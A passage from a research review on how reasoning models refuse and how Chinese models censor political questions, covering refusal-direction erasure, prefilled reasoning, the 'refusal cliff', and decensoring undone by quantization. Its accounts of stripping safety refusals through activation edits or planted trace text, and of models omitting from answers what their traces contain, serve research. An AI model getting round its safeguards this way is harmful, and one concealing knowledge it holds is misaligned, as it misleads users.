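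Shallow alignment seems to have a counterpart inside the network. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced how refusal develops in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. The base model already represented moral content before any safety training, but the refusal direction was mostly new. Its cosine similarity to the closest equivalent in the base model was 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Erasing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero on one set of requests and left the accuracy of the model's moral judgments almost unchanged. The model's refusals had apparently made little use of its ability to tell right from wrong.

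Refusal isn't equally separate in every chat model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same intervention reduced the accuracy of moral judgments from 75% to 60%.

Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of tasks the model can't do, and found a different direction for each. However, pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes the number of directions involved as unsettled, since others may matter even when one direction is enough to change refusal.

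### Erasing the direction in reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the measurement on their four reasoning models. They calculated two directions for each model by comparing cases of consistent refusal with cases of consistent compliance. One direction came from activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and the other from activations averaged over the whole trace.

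The table shows the effect of erasing each direction. The refusal rates cover 487 held-out prompts. The compliance scores, where 0 is a refusal and 1 is full compliance, cover 24 prompts that all four models had always refused.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after (prompt / trace direction) | Compliance score after (prompt / trace direction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distill, Llama 8B | 38.7% | 10.1% / 0.4% | 0.29 / 0.89 |
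| R1 distill, Qwen 7B | 29.8% | 4.1% / 3.9% | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% / 7.5% | 0.60 / 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% / 3.5% | 0.56 / 0.52 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the intervention is less reliable than in chat models. On the 24 hardest prompts, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.50 with the trace direction erased, with a standard deviation of 0.48. Scores can only spread that widely if most are near 0 (refusal) or near 1 (compliance), so the model was still refusing about half the time. The reported refusal rates, which fell to about 10% or less in every case, can miss this because a prompt counted as refused only if its average score was below 0.4. A model could refuse a prompt half the time and still count as complying.

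GPT-OSS-20B's scores have a different explanation. After the researchers erased the prompt direction, about 40% of its traces on these prompts never finished, and some became endless loops or gibberish. The researchers scored the unfinished responses as 0. Finished responses averaged about 0.94, so the intervention mostly either worked or kept the model from finishing.

Erasing the trace direction also damaged reasoning. Scores fell in 10 of 12 comparisons on mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of hard reasoning problems, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. A model that had solved 60% of the problems would then solve 42% to 57%. A drop to 42% is a serious loss, but a drop to 57% amounts to less than one problem on a 30-question mathematics competition.

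Refusal may therefore be more entangled with general ability in reasoning models, but there are other possible explanations. Difference of means picks up everything that distinguishes the two groups. Traces that end in refusal probably contain discussion of laws and ethics, while those that end in compliance contain plans, so erasing the difference could remove some of the model's ability to plan. A small disturbance may also do more harm over thousands of tokens of reasoning than in a short answer. The result for Llama-3.1-8B shows that erasing the difference can have side effects in chat models too. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared their results with published ones for chat models instead of testing corresponding chat models on the same prompts.

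The prompt and trace directions had little in common, which suggests that more than one signal contributes to refusal. The next section describes another direction, linked to thought suppression.

Erasing a direction also changed what the models wrote in their traces. In the earlier example about a fentanyl laboratory, GPT-OSS-20B cited its policy and refused. With the direction erased, it wrote in its trace that the user might be a scientist, and then helped. Erasing the direction may have changed the answer partly by changing the reasoning.

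### How much of the refusal is in the trace

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in the distilled R1 model based on Llama 8B. They took 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused and pushed its activations away from refusal. In some runs the model had to keep its original trace, and in others it wrote a new one while they changed its activations. They also gave the new traces to the unmodified model. The table shows how often the model complied.

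| Trace | Normal activations | Changed activations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 39% |
| Rewritten under the change | 48% | 94% |
| None | not reported | 70% |

The left-hand column gives the clearest evidence that the trace carries part of the restriction. The first two rows have the same request and network, and differ only in the text of the trace. Replacing that text alone turned 48 of the 100 refusals into compliance, about half the effect of the full intervention.

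The right-hand column shows that, with changed activations, the model complied with 94 requests if it could rewrite its trace but only 39 if it had to keep the original. Keeping the original trace therefore preserved 55 refusals. Unlike a chat model, a reasoning model has a trace, and it processes the whole trace again when it writes its answer. If the trace for the burglary request says that breaking in is a crime and that the model should decline, those sentences can restore a refusal signal that the researchers have weakened.

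The two effects are also nearly additive. Changing only the activations produced 39 compliant answers and changing only the trace produced 48, for a total of 87, compared with 94 when both changed. This suggests that the activations and the trace contribute to refusal partly independently. It also fits the finding by Ri and colleagues that a probe can often predict refusal from the first token of the trace. A signal present before the reasoning begins can shape the trace, which then helps maintain the signal.

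The result without a trace is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues attribute the rise in compliance from 39% to 70% to the loss of text that had reinforced refusal. But they don't report how often the unmodified model complies without a trace, so some of the rise could come from making a reasoning model answer in an unfamiliar format. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the trace short made distilled R1 models refuse more, which makes the format explanation less likely. The two findings are compatible if a trace tends to strengthen whichever response it supports. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model normally refuses, where the trace mostly supports refusal, whereas Yin and colleagues included many requests that the model would have answered.

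These percentages are approximate. With 100 requests, the margin of error on a figure of 39% is about 10 points either way, and Yang and colleagues report the highest rate they found across the network's layers. The judge model agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample of 50 responses. These limitations probably don't account for the gaps between 39%, 70% and 94%, but 39% and 48% are too close to tell whether the activations or the trace matter more. The experiment also changed whole traces, so it can't show which sentences had the effect.

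Limited evidence suggests that the trace also matters in a model trained with reinforcement learning. Reblitz-Richardson began GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning with text that argued for one outcome. When the text called a harmless request harmful, the model refused in all 7 cases tested. When the text excused a harmful request, the model complied in 6 of 10 cases that it had always refused before, and in 5 of 10 in a repeat of the test. The samples are tiny, but they show that the model's decision wasn't final before it started to reason.

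### The refusal cliff

A trace may strengthen a refusal, but the late drop in the refusal score, which Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff, suggests that a model can recognize harm in its trace and still not refuse.

The study covered ten reasoning models. Five were distilled R1 models, two of which had extra safety training. The other five were QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking, Skywork-OR1, Phi-4-Reasoning and Hermes 4, which the study classifies as trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The researchers trained the refusal probe on 256 examples, using activations from the very end of the reasoning trace, and it was right on more than 95% of held-out examples. They then applied it to every token.

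Before the drop, the score in the poorly protected models was about as high as in well-protected models of the same family. It fell sharply only at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning trace, and the drop was larger in deeper layers. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking were among the models with little or no drop, and in well-protected models the score sometimes rose at the end. Learning to reason, even with RLVR, therefore doesn't have to cause a sharp drop.

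As the previous section noted, the probe may detect harm instead of an intention to refuse. The researchers trained it at the end of the trace, so its score there should reflect the coming answer, but earlier in the trace the score may only reflect that the text is about something harmful. Reblitz-Richardson found that the two can be separate, since a direction for harmfulness in GPT-OSS-20B was nearly unrelated to one for the later refusal (cosine similarity 0.16). The cliff could then be the point where the probe stops measuring the topic and starts measuring the decision. That would also explain why well-protected models have no cliff, since they detect the harm and then refuse, which keeps the score high throughout.

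Yin and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that cause the drop. They found that a small number of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, pushed the refusal score down at the end of the trace. Turning off the 3% with the strongest effect reduced the unsafe rate to below 10%. This is better evidence than the probe alone because the intervention changed the model's answers. However, they didn't measure over-refusal, so they may have made the model more cautious about everything. They also warn that turning off too many heads can make the output collapse, and that other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one.

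They also used the cliff to choose training data. From about 40,000 safety examples, they picked the 700 with the largest drop and fine-tuned two distilled R1 models on them. The unsafe rate on one set of plain harmful requests fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in the Llama model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the Qwen model. Training on all 40,000 reduced it to 2.5% and 1.0%. These results support the view that the models already recognized harm and needed to learn to act on it. They are weaker evidence for the cliff itself, because the main comparison has no group of 700 randomly chosen examples. Yong and Bach repaired most of the damage in a similar model with 50 examples, which they didn't select by any internal measurement.

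### How the training method changes refusal circuits

These experiments take a finished model and ask how it refuses. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, instead trained models in different ways and compared the results. They started from base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and taught each one to refuse by three methods:

- **Plain SFT:** the model imitates refusals and helpful answers.
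- **Reasoning-augmented SFT:** the examples also include reasoning, written by GPT-4o, that explains why a request is safe or harmful.
- **ORPO:** the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, much as in DPO, without added reasoning.

The table shows unsafe rates on two benchmarks and over-refusal on XSTest.

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT, unsafe | WildJailbreak, unsafe | Over-refusal |
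|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning-augmented SFT | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reasoning-augmented SFT | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning-augmented SFT | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
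| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Adding reasoning to SFT reduced both harmful answers on StrongREJECT and over-refusal in all three models. This looks like better judgment rather than just more caution, which is rare in this literature. But reasoning helped much less on the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, and ORPO without reasoning was safer on both benchmarks.

The over-refusal figures may also be too low for the reasoning-trained models. Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded in other ways. When Yang and colleagues tried a list of such phrases on their distilled R1 model, it caught only 36% of refusals.

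In all three models, the refusal directions from plain SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the signal along the refusal direction built up gradually from layer to layer after reasoning-augmented SFT, but peaked in the middle layers after the other two methods.

Nguyen and colleagues also traced refusal circuits, the sets of components that produce a refusal. They replaced a component's activations on a harmful request with its activations on a harmless one and measured how much the model's tendency to refuse changed. In Llama, the component with the strongest effect was an attention head after plain SFT and a late feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, after reasoning-augmented SFT. The feed-forward layer's effect was 0.90, on a scale where 1 means that replacing the component alone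 completely switches the model's preference between refusing and complying. A single component could therefore still largely determine the outcome, even though the signal built up across many layers. Reasoning changed where the circuit was but didn't clearly make it less fragile.

The differences between model families were often as large as those between training methods. Feed-forward layers dominated in Qwen under every training method. Pushing Llama's activations toward refusal destroyed its performance on a general knowledge test after all three kinds of training, while Gemma's stayed stable. No method gave a model all three properties the researchers wanted: refusal spread over many components, safety that doesn't reduce general ability, and errors that small internal edits can correct.

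ORPO needs pairs of responses, so its training prompts also differed somewhat from those for SFT. The refusal measurements were slightly unstable too. In two runs of the ORPO version of Gemma under the same conditions, 7% of its responses to harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

### Robust to internal changes, exposed through text

Reasoning models probably have modest extra protection against changes to a single internal direction, because the reasoning trace can restore part of a refusal. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, this protection largely disappeared once the model could rewrite its trace, as it does in ordinary use. The protection matters mainly for models that people can download, since users of a hosted service can't alter its activations.

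The trace is a weak point in hosted models too, because an attacker may be able to influence it through the prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which models treated false reasoning in a prompt as their own. Yang and colleagues suggest a defense that would detect a refusal signal in the activations and suppress the trace, so that later reasoning couldn't override the signal. That might help against misleading text, but in their experiment the model was easier to manipulate internally without its trace. The defense would therefore suit a hosted service better than a downloadable model.

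All of this evidence comes from small open models. Yang and colleagues tested only one, which learned to reason by distillation, so the trace could contribute much more or much less to refusal in a large model trained on a written policy. None of these studies compared chat and reasoning models under identical conditions. Qwen3-8B would allow a much fairer test because it can answer with thinking on or off. Researchers could make the same internal change in both modes, use the same requests, and count how many the model still refuses only when it writes a trace.

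## Political censorship in DeepSeek's models and later Chinese models

A reasoning model usually writes something about a harmful request before it refuses. But when DeepSeek's R1 is asked Chinese political questions, it mostly leaves its reasoning trace empty and goes straight to an official position, much as a chat model would. R1 may therefore follow this kind of restriction without reasoning at all.

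### R1's stock answers

Naseh and colleagues took the topics for their 10,030 prompts from China Digital Times, a bilingual news organization that maintains an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They gathered questions on those topics from Reddit and Twitter and used GPT-4o to write about 1,200 more. The final set contains only questions that R1 censored and the reference models didn't.

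R1's reasoning trace was empty on these prompts. It gave a stock answer favorable to the Chinese government 97.3% of the time and refused the other 2.7%, so counting only refusals would miss nearly all of this censorship.

A separate test measured how consistently R1 does this. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive topics, and this time the researchers also kept the ones that R1 answered. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 topics and at least 28 on another 20. It censored the fewest on the Dalai Lama (23), a topic combining smog with the Lei Yang case (22) and the Great Leap Forward (20). These figures imply an overall rate of at least about 95%. Because the topics came from an archive of censored articles, the result applies to subjects that Chinese censors target, not to politics in general.

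The restriction is much weaker in some languages. Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the 10,030 prompts and put them to R1 again.

| Language | Censored |
|---|---|
| English | 100% (by selection) |
| Chinese | 99.6% |
| Korean | 81.3% |
| Farsi | 61.2% |

The English figure is 100% only because the researchers kept the prompts that R1 had censored. R1's answers vary between runs, so a second run in English might have given a slightly lower figure. The Chinese rate suggests that this effect is small and the drop in Farsi is mostly real.

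R1 also showed no sign of censorship when it summarized and translated the 1,965 archived articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on the same topics. It seems to have learned particular answers to direct questions rather than a general rule against writing about these subjects.

### Whether R1 censors more than V3

DeepSeek's chat model V3 censored 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts. It gave 1,296 stock answers and 48 refusals, most of them about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The way the researchers chose the prompts makes it unfair to compare this rate with R1's, which was seven times as high.

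Suppose two models each censor a random half of 1,000 questions. If researchers keep only the 500 that the first model censors, its censorship rate is 100% and the other model's is about 50%, even though both models censor equally often. Naseh and colleagues' prompts make V3 look less censored by comparison in the same way.

The gap is still too large to ignore. To censor as many of the candidate questions as R1 did, V3 would have to censor almost 8,700 that R1 answered, which seems unlikely for two models from the same company. The test on 96 topics would have allowed a fairer comparison, but the researchers ran it only on R1.

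*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test without this selection problem, using ten prompts about Taiwan's sovereignty. When the prompts were in Chinese, R1 passed none and DeepSeek Chat passed five. If the two models were equally likely to pass, all five differences would favor the same model about one time in 16. The paper presents the result as a sign that better reasoning comes with more thorough censorship, but ten prompts and one pair of models can't establish that.

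R1 probably does censor political topics more than V3, but reasoning alone is unlikely to be the cause. If reasoning generally made models stricter, R1 should have been stricter about harmful requests too, but it gave harmful help more often than V3 on most tests. It is more likely that DeepSeek trained R1 on political examples that V3 hadn't seen, or had seen less often. DeepSeek hasn't published that data, so outsiders can't check.

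### Thought suppression

Cyberey and Evans found the same empty traces in three of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. They compared 513 harmful prompts with 1,455 political prompts that the Chinese Communist Party would probably object to. The last column of the table is the share of each model's refusals that had an empty trace.

| Distilled model | Prompts | Refused | Empty trace | Refusals with an empty trace |
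|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Harmful | 6.6% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Political | 25.0% | 59.8% | 99% |
| Qwen 7B | Harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 19% |
| Qwen 7B | Political | 32.4% | 75.3% | 97% |
| Qwen 32B | Harmful | 25.7% | 2.9% | 10% |
| Qwen 32B | Political | 43.6% | 74.8% | 95% |

The models usually reasoned before refusing a harmful request but almost never before refusing a political one. This is the clearest evidence that the same reasoning model can follow two restrictions differently. For example, a model would probably reason about crime before responding to the burglary request, but would apologize immediately when asked about Tiananmen Square.

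Many of the political prompts came from the collection in which Naseh and colleagues had found ordinary harmful requests in a Chinese setting. Those requests can't explain the empty reasoning traces, because the same models rarely left the trace empty on plainly harmful prompts. The refusal rates are less reliable, because Cyberey and Evans searched for stock phrases and would have missed refusals that were worded differently.

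Between 33% and 44% of the political prompts led to an empty trace without a refusal. The answers in these cases often supported the Chinese government's position and tended to concern China's sovereignty. Refusals more often concerned controversial historical events and criticism of political leaders.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, measured how well an empty trace predicts a refusal in 300 responses from DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama model, half of them refusals. About 144 of the 150 refusals had empty traces (a recall of 0.96), but so did about 96 of the 150 other responses. Only 60% of the responses with empty traces were therefore refusals (a precision of 0.60).

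Some of those 96 were short answers to harmless questions, and others were longer statements of official positions. Reciting an official position is also a form of censorship, so the low precision understates how well an empty trace indicates censorship.

Rager and colleagues tested whether an empty trace causes refusals by forcing the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions. The model refused only three, including one about types of tea and their origins, so skipping the reasoning is not enough to make it refuse.

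They also report that the empty trace made a refusal more likely even when the model still answered. They measured how strongly the model favored "Sorry" over "Okay" as its next word, and the gap was 3.43 times as large without reasoning. The three refusals are easier to interpret than this ratio, because a larger gap points toward refusal only if "Sorry" was the favored word. If the model favored "Okay" both times, the same ratio would mean that skipping the reasoning made a refusal less likely.

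Naseh and colleagues found that R1 mostly answers these political questions once it reasons. Its answers may still be incomplete, since *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found sensitive terms in R1's reasoning traces that were missing from its answers.

The simplest explanation for all of this is that DeepSeek trained R1 on examples that paired a political question with an empty trace and a stock answer, and that R1 learned the trace and answer as one unit. Removing the reasoning from R1's response to a question about cookies wouldn't produce a refusal, because R1 never learned a stock answer about cookies. If R1 started to reason about Taiwan, it would already be departing from the response it had learned.

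### A direction that controls whether the model reasons

Cyberey and Evans also found a direction in the activations of the distilled Qwen 7B model that controls whether it reasons. Immediately after the marker that opens the trace, the model writes a blank line if it is about to close the trace and a single line break if it is about to reason. The researchers scored each prompt by the difference between the probabilities of these two tokens, from −1 when the model is certain to reason to 1 when it is certain to suppress reasoning. They then used the scores to find the direction that separates the two cases.

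Political prompts scored highest along this direction on average, followed by harmful and then harmless ones. Pushing the activations one way made the model more likely to skip its reasoning, and pushing them the other way made it less likely. The direction therefore has a causal effect, like the refusal directions in the previous section.

When asked about Taiwan's independence, the unmodified model left its reasoning trace empty and upheld Beijing's One-China principle. With a moderate push toward reasoning, it acknowledged that the question was complex. With a push three times as strong, it described Taiwan as an independent nation. The moderate push shows that the model could discuss the subject. The effect of the stronger push is harder to interpret, because it might have changed the model's position as well as let it reason.

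### Why tests of the distilled models disagree

Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in the six distilled models, which censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts. The rate was lowest for the distilled Llama 70B, at about 15 prompts. But Rager and colleagues found that this model refused topics in all 11 of their categories of Chinese political content, while the original Llama-3.3-70B refused none of them. For the distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, the rates in the table are 60% to 75%, compared with 0.3% or less in Naseh and colleagues' results.

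The most likely reason is a difference in how the trace began. DeepSeek noticed that its models sometimes skip their reasoning, so it recommends starting each output with the opening marker and a line break. Cyberey and Evans' measurements show that this line break signals reasoning, so a model that starts with it can't skip its reasoning in the usual way. Cyberey and Evans supplied only the marker, so the model could still skip its reasoning. Naseh and colleagues don't say how they began the trace, but they followed DeepSeek's recommended temperature and may have followed this advice too.

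The few censored responses they found fit this explanation. Most had some text in the trace, though it wasn't always meaningful. In one, a distilled model introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its trace, pointed the user to the official documentation, and then refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. A model that has to fill in a trace before giving a memorized refusal might well write text like this.

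The two groups also measured different things in the 70B model. Naseh and colleagues estimated a rate over a fixed set of English questions. Rager and colleagues searched for refused topics. They had the model list topics it should avoid, tested each one with several requests, and used the refused topics to look for more. A topic counted as refused if at least half the requests failed. This method can find rare refusals that a fixed set of questions would miss, but it doesn't show how common they are.

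Many of the topics the search found were in Chinese, and so were the requests about them. Naseh and colleagues tested the distilled models only in English. R1's own rates can vary greatly with language.

The precision of the model's weights might also have made a difference. Rager and colleagues describe the 70B model as 8-bit in one part of their appendix and 16-bit in another, and precision had a large effect on a related model they tested.

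Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, considered studying the distilled Llama 70B but left it out because it gave falsehoods much less often than R1. They suggest that starting from an uncensored Llama model had diluted the censorship. The 70B model probably gives R1's stock responses, but less often than R1 does. Running the same prompts with both ways of beginning the trace would show how much of the disagreement comes from that choice.

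### Thirty examples are enough

The empty traces in the distilled Qwen models probably came from DeepSeek's training data, because the original Qwen models didn't produce reasoning traces. Naseh and colleagues tested how easily distillation can pass on censorship. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored responses about Taiwan, then tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan.

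With 30 censored examples, the model censored 191 of the 200 questions, or 95.5%. With ten examples, it censored 82.0%. When those ten were identical refusals instead of R1's varied stock answers, the rate rose to 98.5%, perhaps because one fixed sentence is easier to memorize.

The censorship had little effect on reasoning ability. The censored model scored 43.4% on a graduate-level science test and 81.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 41.9% and 84.6% for a model trained on the same data without the 30 examples. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal that the examples had been added.

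However, a few narrow examples can teach a model a much broader habit than intended. As the researchers added more examples about Taiwan, the model also censored more questions on ten other sensitive topics, none of which appeared in those examples. It also began to leave its trace empty on questions about biology, chemistry and physics, though it still answered them. López-Ávila and colleagues similarly found that training on political manipulation made a model refuse harmless requests of other kinds.

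Yong and Bach needed only 50 examples to restore most refusals of harmful requests in a reasoning model, so both kinds of restriction can be added with few examples. But STAR-1's examples include reasoning about why a request is harmful, while R1's censored responses include no reasoning. A model trained on those responses learns to skip reasoning on certain topics, and may do the same on nonpolitical ones.

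### A "decensored" R1 and quantization

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released R1-1776, a version of R1 meant to be free of political censorship. The company had identified about 300 censored topics and trained R1 further on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Naseh and colleagues ran all 10,030 of their prompts through Perplexity's service and found no censored responses.

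The retrained model, R1-1776, wasn't necessarily more accurate. The researchers compared its answers to a sample of 600 prompts with those the original R1 gave after reasoning. GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer more accurate 58% of the time, and o3 62.5%. In one case R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The comparison relies entirely on the judgments of two OpenAI models, but it suggests that R1 already had much of the relevant knowledge.

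Rager and colleagues then found that the censorship could come back when R1-1776 was quantized. Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, and it usually has little effect on ability. They tested the 70-billion-parameter version in its normal 16-bit form and in an 8-bit form. The 8-bit model refused topics in ten categories of Chinese political content, and the 16-bit model refused none of them. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit model left its trace empty and gave the standard refusal, while the 16-bit model reasoned about the question and described the protests.

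For example, suppose a weight in the censored model is 0.501, and Perplexity's training raises it to 0.504. If quantization rounds weights to the nearest hundredth, both values become 0.50 and the training's effect on that weight disappears. Other weights would have changed enough to round to a different value, so quantization would undo only part of the training. It isn't certain that this happened in R1-1776, but the old behavior returned in its original form, with the same empty trace and apology.

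Ordinary users were affected too. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service had been running the quantized version, although it had tested the unquantized one. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025, and Naseh and colleagues may have run their prompts after the fix.

The retraining seems to have hidden R1's censorship without fully removing it. Training meant to remove a restriction can evidently be as fragile as training that adds one. An audit therefore applies only to the exact model version the auditors tested.

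### Chinese rules and service filters

Chinese rules on AI content apply mainly to services. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them as requiring providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, prohibit services from generating content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a news report, notes that the Measures exempt research and applications that don't serve the public in mainland China. The report found no provision specifically on publishing a model's weights.

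A developer could therefore try to comply by filtering its online service and releasing a less censored model for download. Alibaba's QwQ-32B somewhat fits this pattern. When Naseh and colleagues ran it on their own computers, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, mostly ones about Tiananmen Square. It was much stricter on Alibaba's website. However, the count leaves out any slanted answers QwQ may have given.

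R1's censorship, by contrast, is in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it. DeepSeek may have wanted a single model that could pass Chinese tests by itself. The refusal test in the 2024 draft standard gives developers a reason to train refusals into the model as well as filter the service.

Filters on a model's online service make it hard to learn about the model itself. SpeechMap, a public research project, got an unusually high number of errors from the service for Alibaba's Qwen-Max and interpreted them as an extra layer of censorship. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent whose reply broke off mid-sentence while it was explaining research on DeepSeek's censorship. The next line, in Chinese, said that it couldn't answer for the time being and suggested another topic, and the reply ended with an unknown error.

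A reply that breaks off mid-sentence looks more like the work of a filter than a refusal by the model, which would normally decline at the start or finish its sentence. DeepSeek's service can also withdraw a reply after a second model checks it. Neither mechanism depends on whether the model reasons, so a reasoning model and a chat model behind the same filter could look equally censored even if they would behave very differently without it.

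### Thinking on and off in Qwen3

The best evidence on whether thinking changes political censorship comes from Qwen3-32B, which can answer with thinking on or off. Casademunt and colleagues tested it on 90 questions about 12 sensitive topics, such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They compiled more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini's answers and had a second model check them. A judge model then scored each of Qwen's answers from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. Turning thinking on made no significant difference to Qwen's honesty.

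The researchers generated 960 questions and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, so its scores don't measure how often it censors political questions in general. This selection matters less when comparing thinking on with thinking off, because the same questions were used for both. The researchers also tried to turn off thinking in a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, but it kept reasoning, so the result comes from only one model.

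The researchers also tested three larger models with thinking on: a May 2025 update of R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. All three scored below 30. These are poor results, since the researchers had chosen questions that Qwen3-32B failed, which should have given other models an advantage. A thinking mode doesn't protect a model from political censorship.

This seems to conflict with Naseh and colleagues' finding that the original R1 mostly answers once it reasons. Later models may have learned to censor within their reasoning. Even R1 shows signs of this, since *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* quotes traces in which it reasoned that it should convey the One-China principle accurately. Alternatively, the updated R1 may still leave its trace empty on some questions even with thinking on. Counting empty traces in the newer models would help distinguish these explanations.

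The Qwen models still contained the facts. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave 26% of them over ten attempts at each question, and 73% after the researchers fine-tuned it to be honest about unrelated subjects. Qwen3-32B could also judge whether its own answers were false almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini could. Yong and Bach found a similar gap between recognizing harmful requests and acting on that recognition.

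### Chinese models in 2026

Qwen's newer models still censor heavily when users ask in Chinese. In October 2026 Interpretic AI, a company that publishes a modified version of Qwen3.8-27B, tested the original on 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that a judge model found 98 of the original's answers (86.7%) censored, compared with 4 of the modified version's. Interpretic had an interest in showing a large difference and didn't name the judge model. It published only an overall rate, so the result can't show whether thinking affected censorship.

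These models have users outside China. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, people have downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times, and American companies such as Airbnb and Uber use it.

Liu and colleagues used a more careful design to test what Chinese models refuse. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, were much more likely to refuse the version set in China, which general caution about politics would not explain.

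The models also refused requests for help organizing people more readily than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. For example, they were more likely to refuse to help with a public petition campaign than with a statement about the same policy. Research has found that Chinese censorship of social media also targets organizing more than opinion. The models sometimes refused plain criticism too, although they could tell criticism from organizing when asked to classify the requests.

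The study's design doesn't fully separate a model's own refusals from its provider's filtering, because the researchers counted blocks by the provider as refusals. A filter that looks for words such as "Beijing" could produce the same gap. But the researchers also found the gap in open-weight models, which suggests that at least some of it comes from the weights.

The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that Chinese models are stricter about politics than about other harmful subjects, relative to American models. The difference between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger on political requests than on other harmful requests of similar severity. But each group had only four models, and about a quarter of the possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups would have produced a difference at least that large.

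Refusals are also becoming a poorer measure of censorship. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Chinese and other models hundreds of political questions in several languages. DeepSeek's latest model often refused, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead. R1's stock answers were an early example of this, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that the newer models have become more open.

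Some models have become more willing to criticize the Chinese government. GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when Ozerov asked whether China violates human rights, and cited the United Nations and others. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), 10 of 19 models from various countries were almost as willing to help with factual claims critical of China as with other political claims (a drop of less than 10 percentage points). *InfoOps Bench* attributes some of the remaining blocking to providers rather than the models.

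Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that researchers at the China Media Project got Qwen3 to set out its guidelines for questions about China's international reputation, and that the guidelines called for a positive answer. This is suggestive evidence at best of what Qwen3 learned to aim for, because a model can invent a plausible account of its own rules.

The newer models' political positions also depend on details that have little to do with the question. Ozerov found that Chinese models gave more favorable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Answers were generally less favorable when a model was told that a US company was using it, or when a Chinese model ran inside software for coding agents. Asking for a yes or no instead of a free-form answer sometimes changed the results substantially.

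That much variation would be a clear sign of brittleness in a restriction on burglary advice, but it is harder to judge here. Chinese rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so a model that censored less for an American company would be following those rules quite closely. Ozerov's results don't show whether the models learned where the rules apply or just imitate the political views common in each language and setting.

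## What the visible reasoning reveals about a restriction

Most reasoning models write some reasoning before they refuse or evade a question, and that text might reveal a restriction. It might mention a policy, as GPT-OSS-20B's trace did when the model refused the fentanyl request. It might also include content that the answer leaves out, or contain no sign that a restriction exists.

### Traces that cite a policy

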